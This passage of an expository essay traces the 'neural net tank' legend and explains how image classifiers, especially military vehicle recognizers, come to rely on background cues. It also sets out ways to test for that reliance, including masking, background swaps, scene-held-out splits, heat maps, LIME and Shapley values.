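Much of this is believable. Someone retelling the story can drop a "perhaps" without being dishonest, and the word "legend" disappeared from Dreyfus's own text within a year. The fifth step would also explain why the endings in the table differ so much, since Fredkin's question had no ending and each teller had to supply one.

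The first step, linking Fredkin's account to Philco's work, is the weak one. Fredkin never mentioned Philco, Kanal or Randall. Branwen connected them because the target, the period and the kind of machine match. But Fredkin remembered a "random net", which suits a perceptron with randomly wired inputs better than Philco's orderly design. Other groups were offering learning machines for aerial photographs in the same years, including the developers of the perceptron and of CONFLEX I, and a speaker from any of them could have given the talk. Fredkin also found the difference in sunshine obvious, whereas the lighting in Philco's photographs was apparently uniform.

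This mismatch affects the whole argument, because Branwen uses the Philco work both to identify the talk and to show that the network in it was sound. If the speaker was from Philco and the system already used Philco's brightness-removing filter, Fredkin's objection was probably mistaken, though the network could still have responded to shadows. But if the speaker came from somewhere else, the filter is irrelevant, and Fredkin may have been right about a network nobody has identified.

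Branwen's essay makes a stronger claim in its introduction than in its detailed discussion. In the introduction, Branwen writes that the work behind the story "could not have run into the issue" because the researchers had built their data set correctly. In the discussion, Branwen calls parts of the 1964 paper opaque and says only that it is unclear whether the method could have fitted overall brightness. The published evidence supports only the more cautious claim.

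### What the missing records prove

The absence of any report counts against the story, but how much it counts depends on how likely a real failure was to leave a public trace. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

odds after the search = odds before × *P*(no record found | it happened) / *P*(no record found | it did not happen)

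If the event never happened, a search will find no genuine record of it, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. If an openly published project would have left a findable record of such a failure four times in five, the top is 0.2, and a person who began with even odds should end at 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. If a secret project would have left a findable record only one time in five, the top is 0.8, and the same person should end at 4 to 5, a probability of about 44%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a fruitless search is much weaker evidence against a failure in a secret project than in an open one.

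Secrecy was a factor here, as the fate of Philco's final reports shows. Companies also did not want to publicize failures, and an embarrassed contractor could have dropped a project without recording why.

Branwen answers that half a century has passed, and other projects should have led to follow-up work or to reports that the government has since declassified. Some reports have come out. The CIA released the 1966 slit-scanner study in 2005, which shows that unimpressive results on tanks could survive in the files. But the study also counts against Branwen's further argument that tanks were not a major concern of early neural-network research. Branwen relied partly on literature searches, which mostly returned papers about tanks for mixing chemicals and could easily miss a report like the 1966 study.

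Most of the evidence that the story happened has the opposite weakness, because it comes from memory. Fredkin wrote about fifty years after the talk, and Brew thirty-three years after hearing about the pigeons. Neither had a reason to lie, but people who have heard a good story many times can easily remember its details as their own experience. No document from the time supports either man on the point that matters.

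The story as usually told has no support. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon rejected such a network, that anyone took the 200 photographs, or that a team looked at its pictures again and noticed the weather. A teacher who uses the story should call it a legend, as the Dreyfuses did the first time. Fredkin's question is a plausible origin for the story, and probably the best available, but the evidence for it is one man's late recollection, and its link to Philco is a guess. Some unpublished project may still have made the mistake the story describes. Philco's classified final reports could show whether that team ever tested its recognizer on photographs from another day, and a program of the Los Angeles meeting could show who was speaking when Fredkin asked his question.

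## How a classifier comes to rely on the background

Fredkin's question, whether a network had learned brightness instead of tanks, would be fair to ask about many collections of military images because of how they are made. An army that wants a recognizer for ten kinds of vehicle, some of them foreign, may have only one specimen of each. It has to bring the vehicle to a test range, find a crew and book an aircraft that carries the sensor. Taking hundreds of images in one session costs far less than repeating the session elsewhere in another season. When each vehicle is imaged in only one session, it has its own patch of ground, its own weather and sometimes its own sensor settings, so a classifier could identify the vehicle from these differences alone.

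The differences between sessions can be slight. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the vehicles in the MSTAR radar collection all stood on flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation still affect the echoes. The link between the grass and the type of vehicle parked on it comes entirely from how the collectors gathered the data.

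Even with a few more sessions, some difference between them may still separate tanks from trucks. Suppose an army photographs tanks in three sessions and trucks in three others, and each session is equally likely to be sunny or cloudy. The chance that the weather separates tanks from trucks perfectly is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. But sessions also differ in other properties, such as soil moisture, length of grass, season and time of day. With twenty such properties, each independent and equally likely to take either of two values, the chance that at least one separates tanks from trucks perfectly is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47%, however many images the army takes in each session.

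Training then strengthens any cue that predicts the label. In a network with a single layer of weights, the usual algorithm changes the weight on each pixel after each image by

change = *η* × (correct answer − network's answer) × brightness of the pixel

where *η* is a small constant. The formula is the same for a pixel on the turret and a pixel in the grass. If the grass is reliably brighter in the pictures of tanks, the weights on it grow. Deeper networks need a longer calculation, but it has no term for what a pixel shows either. A random split finally copies the coincidence into the held-out test, which therefore cannot expose it.

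The same thing happens outside the military. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Since some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, the network could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone.

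### A worked example with two cues

A small calculation shows how much a background cue can raise accuracy in one setting and lower it in another. Its setup resembles the artificial data that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) used in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* to compare networks with the best possible rule.

Suppose a computer reduces every image to two numbers, *s* for the shape of the vehicle and *b* for the appearance of the ground. Half the images show tanks and half show trucks. Within each class, the two numbers are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The average of *s* is +0.5 for tanks and −0.5 for trucks, a difference of 1. Because the tanks and trucks stood on different ground, the average of *b* is +1.5 for tanks and −1.5 for trucks, a difference of 3.

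The best rule adds up the evidence from each cue, measured as the logarithm of how much more probable the observed number is for a tank than for a truck. For bell curves with a variance of 1, this comes to

evidence from shape = ½[(*s* + 0.5)² − (*s* − 0.5)²] = *s*

evidence from background = ½[(*b* + 1.5)² − (*b* − 1.5)²] = 3*b*

The rule therefore answers "tank" whenever *s* + 3*b* is above zero. It gives the background three times the weight of the shape.

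On held-out images from the same collection, the average total for a tank is 0.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 5. The variance is 1² + 3² = 10, so the standard deviation is about 3.16, and the average is 5/3.16 = 1.58 standard deviations above zero. Under a normal distribution, 94.3% of tanks therefore have a positive total. Totals for trucks have the same distribution with the sign reversed, so the accuracy is about 94%.

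Now suppose the army uses the rule where tanks and trucks stand on both kinds of ground equally often. A tank on tank ground still has a 94.3% chance of being classified correctly. For a tank on truck ground, the average total is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, which is 1.26 standard deviations below zero, so the chance of a correct classification is only 10.3%. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, about 52%. Accuracy is also about 52% if every vehicle stands on truck ground, because the rule then classifies 94% of the trucks correctly but only 10% of the tanks.

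A rule that ignored the background would classify an image as a tank whenever *s* is above zero. The average *s* for tanks is half a standard deviation above zero, so the rule would be correct 69% of the time in every case.

| Rule | Held-out images | Ground unrelated to vehicle | Ground swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background, weighted 1 to 3 | 94% | 52% | 10% |
| Background alone | 93% | 50% | 7% |
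| Shape alone | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Removing the background lowers the score by 25 percentage points in the held-out test but raises it by 17 in the new place. A developer who chose between the rules by their held-out scores would reject the one that works better in the field. Shaya (2026) measured the same reversal in radar images of vehicles (*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*).

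The rule that uses both cues is the best one for the collection, so a learning algorithm that finds it is working correctly. Unlike the network in the tank story, this rule also uses the vehicle. Classifiers usually rely on the background to some degree, rather than entirely or not at all. The held-out score is a poor measure of how much they rely on it, because the rule that uses only the background scores just one point lower than the rule that uses both.

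### Why networks favor the easier cue

In the worked example, the background adds information because the shape is a weak cue. In real photographs, a tank is often clear enough to identify by shape alone. The best rule would then ignore the background, but networks frequently rely on it anyway.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced this behavior in a simple linear model. Each of their 1,000 training examples was a list of 300 numbers. One number, +1 or −1, always gave the correct answer. Another, +10 or −10, was a shortcut that matched the correct answer in 90% of the examples. The other 298 were random noise. The model could have scored 100% on both the training examples and new ones by using only the first number. After training, it scored 100% on the training examples but below 40%, worse than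 guessing, on new examples in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time.

Standard training on such data moves toward the rule that classifies every training example correctly by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. This favors the shortcut, which is ten times as large as the correct cue, so a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the correct cue. The model used the shortcut for the 900 or so examples that fitted it and memorized the noise in the remaining 100. Its accuracy was only about 30% on new examples like the ones it had memorized. The model had both learned a shortcut and overfitted, and neither problem was visible in its perfect training score.

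Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the image. In their experiments, neural networks relied more on a sufficiently available cue than on a more predictive one, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The likely explanation is that Hermann and colleagues' main experiments included no irrelevant numbers, so a linear model had no way to memorize the exceptions.

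They also tested availability with pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's color indicated the class. A standard image network relied too heavily on the circle when it was much larger than the square, even if the square's color was the better guide. This matters for backgrounds because they usually cover more of the image than the target does. In ATRNet-STAR, a radar collection of civilian vehicles that Shaya used, the chips are 128 pixels on a side and the typical box around a vehicle is 45 by 45, so a typical vehicle takes up at most about 12% of the chip.

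Training tends to find a simple function among those that fit the training data, a general tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme example from a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each picture in one class showed a handwritten 0 beside a photograph of a car, and each picture in the other showed a handwritten 1 beside a photograph of a truck. Either the digit or the vehicle was enough to identify the class, but every network the team trained used only the digit, and swapping the vehicle did not change the answer. Larger networks and several standard methods for making networks more robust did not help.

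Speed of learning is part of the explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyze networks in a simplified mathematical form, in which the error associated with each feature shrinks over time *t* in proportion to

e^(−*ηλt*)

where *λ* is a number that depends on the network and the data. Features shared by many training examples have a large *λ*. If *λ* is ten times as large for the background as for the shape, then by the time the background error has fallen to 1%, the shape error is still at 63%. Radar networks behave in a similar way: Li and colleagues found that the relative contribution of clutter rose early in training.

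*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the shortcut to be learned faster at the start:

*β*ₛ(2*α* − 1) > *β*꜀

Here *β*ₛ and *β*꜀ are the strengths of the shortcut and of the intended cue, and *α* is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If the shortcut always agrees, the classifier relies on it whenever it is stronger than the intended cue. If it agrees in 90% of the examples, it has to be at least 1.25 times as strong, and at 50% no strength is enough. The worst case is a collection in which every vehicle has its own site, because the background then always agrees with the label.

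The head start matters because later training may not correct it. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Lim and colleagues find that shortcut features keep a large influence even after training has finished. They also dispute part of Puli's explanation, because in their analysis the preference for shortcuts can persist when the training method controls the margins. The two accounts are compatible if margins are one cause among several.

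Which cues are easy to learn depends on the network and the training algorithm as well as the images. The network that sorted stars and moons by their position had a separate weight for every pixel. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used that shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training algorithms, the standard stochastic gradient descent and the newer Muon, on pictures of digits with a telltale pixel. Stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant cue, and worse when the pixel was bright.

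Most of these experiments use artificial data in which the researchers made the shortcut large, bright or simple. They show that a network can rely on an easy cue instead of a harder one that would be sufficient, but not that the ground is always the easier cue. In a radar chip, the vehicle is often the brightest thing in view. An engineer has to measure whether a particular recognizer uses the ground.

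### Near-duplicate images

A random split can also inflate a score when the network has learned no general rule about the background. Cameras and radars record in sequences, so neighboring images are nearly the same. Shaya points out that radar chips of one vehicle from adjacent viewing angles are near-duplicates, and so never re-splits the chips at random, although one of the official ATRNet-STAR splits in the study is random. If a developer holds out 30% of a long sequence at random, a held-out image has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one of its two neighbors in the training set. Researchers call this overlap leakage, and it lets a network answer correctly by matching the image to one it has memorized, including the same bush in the same corner.

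*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-center hardware, defines a leakage rate:

*L* = test images with a near-duplicate in the training set / all test images

To find near-duplicates, the researchers reduced each image to a 64-bit code and grouped images whose codes differed from a central image's code in at most 6 bits. A random split of their collection had a leakage rate of 75%. When they kept each group on one side of the split, the rate was necessarily zero.

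The mistake is common among professionals. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an engineer describes pooling images from several vehicles and randomly assigning 70% to training and 30% to validation. Four other participants give similar accounts.

Scores can fall sharply when related samples are kept on the same side of the split between training and test data. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) reports on a classifier that told two drone models apart by their radio signals. When short segments were split at random, it scored 0.742 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When all segments of a recording were kept on the same side, it scored 0.455, about chance level. The change made little difference to detecting whether a drone was present at all, although some leakage remained in that test. For infrared images taken from drones, *Aerial Person Detection under Edge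 Constraints* (2026) reports a detection rate of 32.7% on the published split and 12.3% when whole blocks of images were held out. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because they chose the detector's cue using images from some of the held-out blocks.

These drops can have causes other than reliance on the background. *EchoHawk* (2026) explains that, in sound recordings of drones, clips from one session share the background, the recording channel and the individual drone. A classifier that had memorized one drone would also lose accuracy when the session changed.

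Keeping sequences whole is not always enough, since two sequences can show the same place. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) compares cameras for guiding farm machinery. When the researchers split the data by driving sequence, near-infrared seemed better than color at finding the edges of rice paddies. When they held out entire sites, the advantage disappeared. They also found that near-duplicate frames make results look too certain. One difference was statistically significant when they treated every frame as a separate observation, but not when they treated each driving sequence as a single observation.

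### More images from the same places

Collecting more images from the same sites in response to a poor result leaves the link between site and vehicle unchanged. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) tested the effect of adding images from the same sites, using photographs of animals from fixed cameras at ten training locations. With a quarter of the images from each location, the classifier's accuracy at new locations was 80.6%. With half it was 83.0%, and doubling the data again to include all the images raised it only to 83.4%.

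Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when more data helps. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length in bits is

*L* + *N* × *D*

where *L* is the length of the rule itself, *N* is the number of training images and *D* is the average number of extra bits needed per image because the rule predicts imperfectly. A background rule has a small *L*. A shape rule has a larger *L*, but pays off if it predicts better. The shape rule becomes the shorter description once

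*N* > (*L*(shape) − *L*) / (*D* − *D*(shape))

Suppose the shape rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the background rule. If the background rule wastes 0.1 bits more per image than the shape rule, the classifier switches from the background rule to the shape rule at 10,000 images. But if each vehicle appears only at its own site, the background rule fits every image and wastes no bits. The shape rule can't waste fewer, so adding more images from the same sites never causes the switch. Adding images of the same vehicles on other ground would cause it, because the background rule would be wrong more often.

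More data can even do harm. Marty and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits with small watermark patterns that helped predict the label but took many examples to learn. The networks relied on the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more. Across all the experiments, the switching points predicted by their theory closely matched those observed, with a correlation of 0.976, although the theory assumes that each rule uses only one cue and real networks blend several. In a large military collection, the exact arrangement of stones and bushes at each test site could have the same effect as the watermarks.

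Collecting training data from more places usually helps more than collecting more data from the same places. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), robots generally did better in unfamiliar surroundings when the same amount of training data came from more locations, and the benefit showed no sign of leveling off at 64 locations. But in *CFC26* (2026), a benchmark for counting fish in sonar recordings, training on an older, narrower set of rivers worked well for the Dungeness, which is close to one of them, and adding distant rivers seemed to dilute the relevant data. The same narrow training failed badly on less similar rivers. A recognizer tested at a site near the original test range could therefore look reliable while still depending on the local ground.

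## How to test whether a recognizer uses the target or its surroundings

To find out whether a recognizer depends on the ground around a vehicle, an evaluator has to change the images by removing the target, removing the background, putting the target on different ground, or collecting new pictures somewhere else. Some of these tests involve training a new network to measure whether the background in a collection contains information about the label. Others measure whether the finished recognizer relies on that information.

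A background can contain plenty of information that a particular recognizer ignores. In the earlier example with two cues, a rule that used only the ground classified 93% of the held-out images correctly, and it would still do so if the army adopted a different rule that ignored the ground.

### Training new networks on part of the image

In background-only training, the tester removes the target from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and compares its accuracy with chance. If accuracy is well above chance, the surroundings carry information about the label. Shaya did this with radar image chips by centering a square on each vehicle and setting every pixel inside it to zero. The square was the same size on every chip, because a square fitted to each vehicle would have revealed the vehicle's size.

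Shaya also adjusted the contrast of each chip using only the visible pixels. If the adjustment had included the vehicle's pixels, a very bright vehicle could have made the grass around it darker, and a network could have used the darker grass as a clue even with the vehicle removed.

The same accuracy means different things for different numbers of classes. A simple correction is

(accuracy − chance level) / (100% − chance level)

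Shaya's background-only network scored 63.3% on the 40 vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR, where chance is 2.5%, so its score corrected for chance is 62%. With only two classes, chance would be 50%, and the same 63.3% would correct to 27%.

The square can also be too small. In a radar image, a vehicle casts a dark shadow where the beam does not reach the ground, and the shadow's outline depends on the vehicle's shape. If the radar points 15 degrees below the horizontal, a vehicle 2.5 meters tall casts a shadow about 9.3 meters long (2.5/tan 15°) on flat ground. A square that covers the vehicle may leave the end of the shadow visible, so the network may still be using the target. The tester can check by enlarging the square. In Shaya's MSTAR test, accuracy hardly changed when the square grew from 64 to 96 pixels on a side, which suggests that leftover shadow was not the main cue.

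In target-only training, the tester instead blanks everything except the target, then trains and tests a new network. A high score shows that the target is enough to identify the class, but the visible area usually includes some ground. For ATRNet-STAR, Shaya left an 80-by-80-pixel square visible, and the typical 45-by-45 box around a vehicle fills less than a third of it. A mask that follows the vehicle's outline would remove more of the ground if the outline is accurate. In background-only training, however, the same mask would leave a vehicle-shaped hole that the network could use to identify the vehicle.

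On MSTAR, Shaya's target-only network scored 98.5% and the background-only network about 75%. The two scores need not add up to 100%, because either part of the image alone is often enough to classify it correctly.

A further control tests whether the mask's position or shape reveals the class. A new network receives only a black-and-white map of which pixels were visible. If vans tended to sit left of center and trucks right of center, this network would score above chance. In Shaya's test on ATRNet-STAR it scored 5.2%, so the mask's position and shape explain little of the 63.3% scored from the background. The control is unnecessary on MSTAR because every vehicle is in the center and all the maps are identical. It does not detect other traces of editing.

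### Masking parts of the image for a finished recognizer

In a masking test, the tester hides the target or the background from a network already trained on whole images. The network's weights stay fixed, so any change in its answers reflects how that particular network responds to the masking. But its training images probably contained no blank regions, so it may respond to the blank itself.

The two-cue rule, which answers "tank" when *s* (shape) + 3*b* (ground) is above zero, shows how much the way of hiding the ground can matter. Setting *b* to 0 hides the ground without favoring either class, and accuracy falls from 94% to 69%, which is what the shape alone can achieve. But if a black rectangle registers as *b* = −2, which is more typical of trucks than the average truck's ground, the total becomes *s* − 6, which is negative for practically every vehicle. The rule then labels practically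 every vehicle a truck and scores 50%, although the shape is still fully visible.

Results on real radar images are ambiguous in the same way. Shaya cites an MSTAR experiment by Belloni and colleagues in which a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the background clutter. Shaya's own network, trained on targets alone, scored 98.5% on similar input. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the targets alone clearly contained enough information to identify the vehicles. Belloni's classifier may not have learned to use that information, or removing the clutter may have interfered with its use.

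The tester should therefore repeat the test with several kinds of filling, such as black, average gray, random noise and a blurred copy of the original. If the results differ widely, the filling is affecting them. Black is a particularly poor choice for hiding radar shadows because they are already nearly black, so the image barely changes. Li and colleagues instead used weak random noise that differed from target, shadow and clutter. When hiding the target, the tester can also blank an equally large patch of ground in another copy of the image. If that lowers accuracy just as much, the blank patch itself is probably causing the drop.

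Masking one region at a time also fails when the regions provide the same information. Suppose a recognizer gives the right answer whenever either the vehicle or the ground is visible. Hiding only one of them doesn't change the answer, so a careless tester could conclude that the recognizer uses neither.

### Background swaps

A tester can avoid leaving a blank area in the image by swapping the background. The tester cuts out the vehicle with its shadow, pastes both onto ground from another image, and checks whether the recognizer's answer changes. This imitates moving the vehicle, but the editing leaves its own traces, such as a visible seam or sunlight from two directions. In radar images, some echoes bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, and pasting cannot recreate them for the new ground.

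To separate these effects, the tester can make two sets of swapped images. In one set, each vehicle appears on another patch of ground from its own site, and in the other, it appears on ground from another class's site. Editing leaves seams in both sets. Suppose a recognizer scores 95% on the original images, 90% on ground from the same site and 60% on ground from another class's site. Editing then accounts for the first 5 points of the drop, and the change of site accounts for the other 30.

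The tester can also check which wrong classes the recognizer picks when a target is shown on another class's ground. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the recognizer would pick the class the ground came from in about 11% of its errors. If it picks that class far more often, it is treating the ground as evidence for the class. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues measured accuracies of only 50 to 60% on MSTAR after swapping the clutter in the test images.

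A tester can also change one property of the ground and leave the rest alone. Li and colleagues suspected that networks were using the brightness of the clutter relative to the vehicle, which they expressed as the signal-to-clutter ratio:

SCR = 20 × log₁₀(mean brightness of target / mean brightness of clutter)

To change the ratio from SCR to a new value SCR′, they multiplied every clutter pixel by

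*α* = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

Going from 14 to 11 decibels, for example, makes the clutter about 41% brighter but keeps the pattern of bright and dark points in the grass the same, so the method can separate reliance on brightness from reliance on texture.

### Empty scenes and new places

The simplest way to avoid the problems of editing is to photograph the same spot without the vehicle. A detector that reports a tank there is responding to something else in the scene. A classifier that has to choose among ten vehicles will name one even if the picture shows only grass, so a single answer isn't evidence that it uses the background. But if, over many such photographs, it names the vehicle that used to stand there much more often than 10% of the time, the ground is influencing it.

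The light and the ground must not change between the pictures with and without the vehicle. In Blay Whitby's version of the tank story, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes, the photographer takes the pictures of the empty range from the same angles, but after lunch, when the shadows have moved. A tester should photograph the empty ground just before the vehicle arrives and again just after it leaves, and watch for track marks, which can reveal the vehicle's position.

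A crew can also swap backgrounds physically by driving two vehicles to each other's positions and photographing them again. The new images have no seams or false lighting, but taking them costs as much as any other session at a test range, so a tester can make far fewer swaps this way than on a computer.

In a scene-held-out test, all the test images come from places that supplied no training images. With five sites, the developer can train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each site has been tested. The developer needs to report the results for each site, since an average can hide one where the recognizer fails. Even ten thousand images from one new site show only how the recognizer performs at that site.

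This test is closest to actual use but the hardest to interpret, because a new site usually changes more than the background. Shaya found that a radar network lost 15 to 20 points for every 15 degrees between the radar's downward angle in the test images and the nearest angle in training. If the aircraft flew higher over the new site, the change in angle alone could therefore cause a large drop. The chance level can also change. One of the new scenes in ATRNet-STAR contains only 11 of the 40 vehicle types, so guessing among those 11 gives 9.1%, compared with 2.5% for all 40.

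Testers can reduce the ambiguity by combining a change of scene with masking. Shaya trained three networks on images from the same two scenes, one on whole chips, one on backgrounds alone and one on targets alone, then tested all three on new scenes. The target-only network scored 30.8% on the new scenes, compared with 22.8% for the whole-chip network. A change of viewing angle could not easily explain that difference, since both networks faced the same change.

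### How heat maps work

The tests so far require the tester to suspect something in advance. A heat map instead starts from the recognizer's answer for one image and colors the regions estimated to have influenced that answer. Several methods produce such maps, and their results can differ because the methods measure different things.

The Department of Defense describes the basic saliency map, which estimates how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input. If making one pixel slightly brighter would raise the score for "tank" a lot, the map marks that pixel strongly.

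Grad-CAM works with larger features. A late layer of a convolutional network contains a stack of small grids, each recording where a certain pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the class score would rise, on average, if the values in each grid *A*ₖ rose slightly. It uses this average *a*ₖ as a weight and adds up the grids:

map = max(0, *a*₁*A*₁ + *a*₂*A*₂ + …)

The maximum removes the regions that count against the class, and the software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. Many networks shrink an image's width and height by a factor of 32 before the last layer, so a chip of 128 by 128 pixels yields a map of 4 by 4 cells. A vehicle 45 pixels long spans one or two cells each way, and those cells also cover the ground beside it.

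Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the class score. Each unit passes its share of the score to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a share of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. This repeats layer by layer down to the pixels, and in the method's basic form the shares in each layer add up to the class score.

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", does not need access to the network's interior. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For an image, the method works as follows:

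1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighboring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a different random selection of patches grayed out, and record the network's score for every copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up one number for each visible patch, and keep only a limited number of patches, such as ten.

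The fourth step chooses the numbers *w* that minimize

Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *w* · *z*′)²

where *f*(*z*) is the network's score for the copy *z*, *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible, and *π*(*z*) is the weight for resemblance. The patches with the largest positive numbers make up the explanation. LIME is in effect a large set of masking tests on one image, so it inherits their weakness: the network has to judge pictures full of gray holes.

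### The wolf and husky study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. They first looked at ten of the classifier's answers without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations.

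| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, though some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same ten pictures a second time. The task was also easy to explain with a heat map because the classifier used a single cue, snow, which occupied a definite part of the picture and which everyone could recognize. Background cues in speckled radar clutter are harder for an analyst to locate and recognize.

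The wolf-and-dog study measured whether people could detect a planted shortcut, so it provides no evidence about how often networks learn one by accident. Later writers have treated the shortcut as accidental. For example, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 article in which a network turns out to have learned to tell snow from grass instead of wolves from dogs.

Ribeiro and colleagues also compared two text classifiers that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One learned from the original messages, and the other from a version without many of the misleading words. The first classifier did better in the held-out test, with 94.0% against 88.6%, but worse on new web pages, with 57.3% against 69.0%. People without expertise in machine learning were good at choosing the better classifier from the explanations, but would have chosen the worse one if they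 had relied on the held-out scores. This is stronger evidence for explanations than the husky study, because the misleading words were already in the data. However, readers can use a word's meaning to judge whether it is relevant, which they often can't do with a patch of ground.

### How heat maps can mislead

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network, but not which property of those parts mattered. Heat on a vehicle may reflect its shape, paint or brightness. Heat along the vehicle's outline is even harder to interpret, because the outline depends on the contrast between the vehicle and the ground.

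Cues that cover the whole picture are a worse problem. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME could not explain a network that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because no single patch produces the tone. Marvin Minsky's version of the tank story, in which one roll of film came out darker, is a similar case. If a network only measured the average brightness of 100 equal patches, graying out any one of them would barely change the result. The resulting heat map would be faint and spread over sky, trees and tank alike, and a viewer who saw heat on the tank could wrongly conclude that the network was recognizing it. Comparing the average brightness of the two sets of photographs would reveal the fault immediately.

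The maps also depend on the user's settings. *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* notes criticism that LIME is highly unstable when its parameters change. An evaluator should therefore draw the map several times, with different patches and random selections, and disregard regions that appear in only some of the maps.

Even a stable map can be impossible to interpret. A project at Carleton College applied LIME to a picture of a cat in a carton, which a network had labeled "carton". The map marked the cat and several stray corners in the background. We can't tell from the map alone whether the network used the cat, perhaps because cats often sit in cartons in its training pictures, or whether LIME was wrong.

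One way to check a saliency map is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects edges in the picture rather than anything the network learned. A better precaution is to test what the map suggests. If it marks a row of bushes, the tester can remove the bushes, or add them to pictures of another vehicle, and see whether the network's answer changes.

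### Shapley values for target, shadow and clutter

Li and colleagues objected that maps of single pixels do not measure the overall influence of a region. They divided each radar chip into target, shadow and clutter, and calculated a Shapley value for each region. In game theory, a Shapley value is a player's share of the team's winnings, based on what that player adds.

Here the players are the three regions, and the winnings are the network's score for the correct class. Let *v*(*R*) be the score when only the regions in the set *R* are visible and noise replaces the others. The Shapley value of region *i* is

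*φ*(*i*) = Σ [|*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*R* with *i*) − *v*(*R*)]

where *n* is the number of regions, |*R*| is the number of regions in *R*, and the sum runs over every set *R* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is what region *i* adds to the regions already visible. The first bracket makes the result an average over all the orders in which the regions could appear. With three regions, it gives a weight of 1/3 when *i* appears first, 1/3 when it appears last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can appear second.

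Suppose a network gives these scores for one chip:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Target | 4 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Clutter | 3 |
| Target and shadow | 6 |
| Target and clutter | 8 |
| Shadow and clutter | 4 |
| All three | 10 |

Clutter adds 3 when it appears first. It adds 4 to the target (8 − 4), 3 to the shadow (4 − 1) and 4 to the two together (10 − 6). Its Shapley value is therefore

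*φ*(clutter) = 3/3 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 4/3 = 3.5

The same calculation gives 5 for the target and 1.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to the full score of 10, so clutter accounts for 35% of it. In the eight networks that Li and colleagues examined on MSTAR, clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%.

They also calculated the interaction between two regions, which is how much the regions add together beyond what they add separately. For the target and clutter in the example, the interaction is 8 − 4 − 3 = 1 without the shadow and 10 − 6 − 4 + 1 = 1 with it, so the average is 1. Interactions reveal redundancy that masking one region at a time misses. If the target alone, the clutter alone and both together all give a score of 1, each region has a Shapley value of ½, and their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The negative value means that the regions duplicate each other.

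With three regions, the calculation needs only eight versions of each image, whereas an exact calculation for thousands of separate pixels would be impossible. But seven of the eight versions have noise in place of at least one region, so the choice of noise affects the result. A region's value can be negative if replacing it with noise raises the score for the correct class. Li and colleagues took the outlines of the regions from computer models of the vehicles, and these did not always match the radar image. Where an outline is too small, the calculation counts the edge of the vehicle as clutter.

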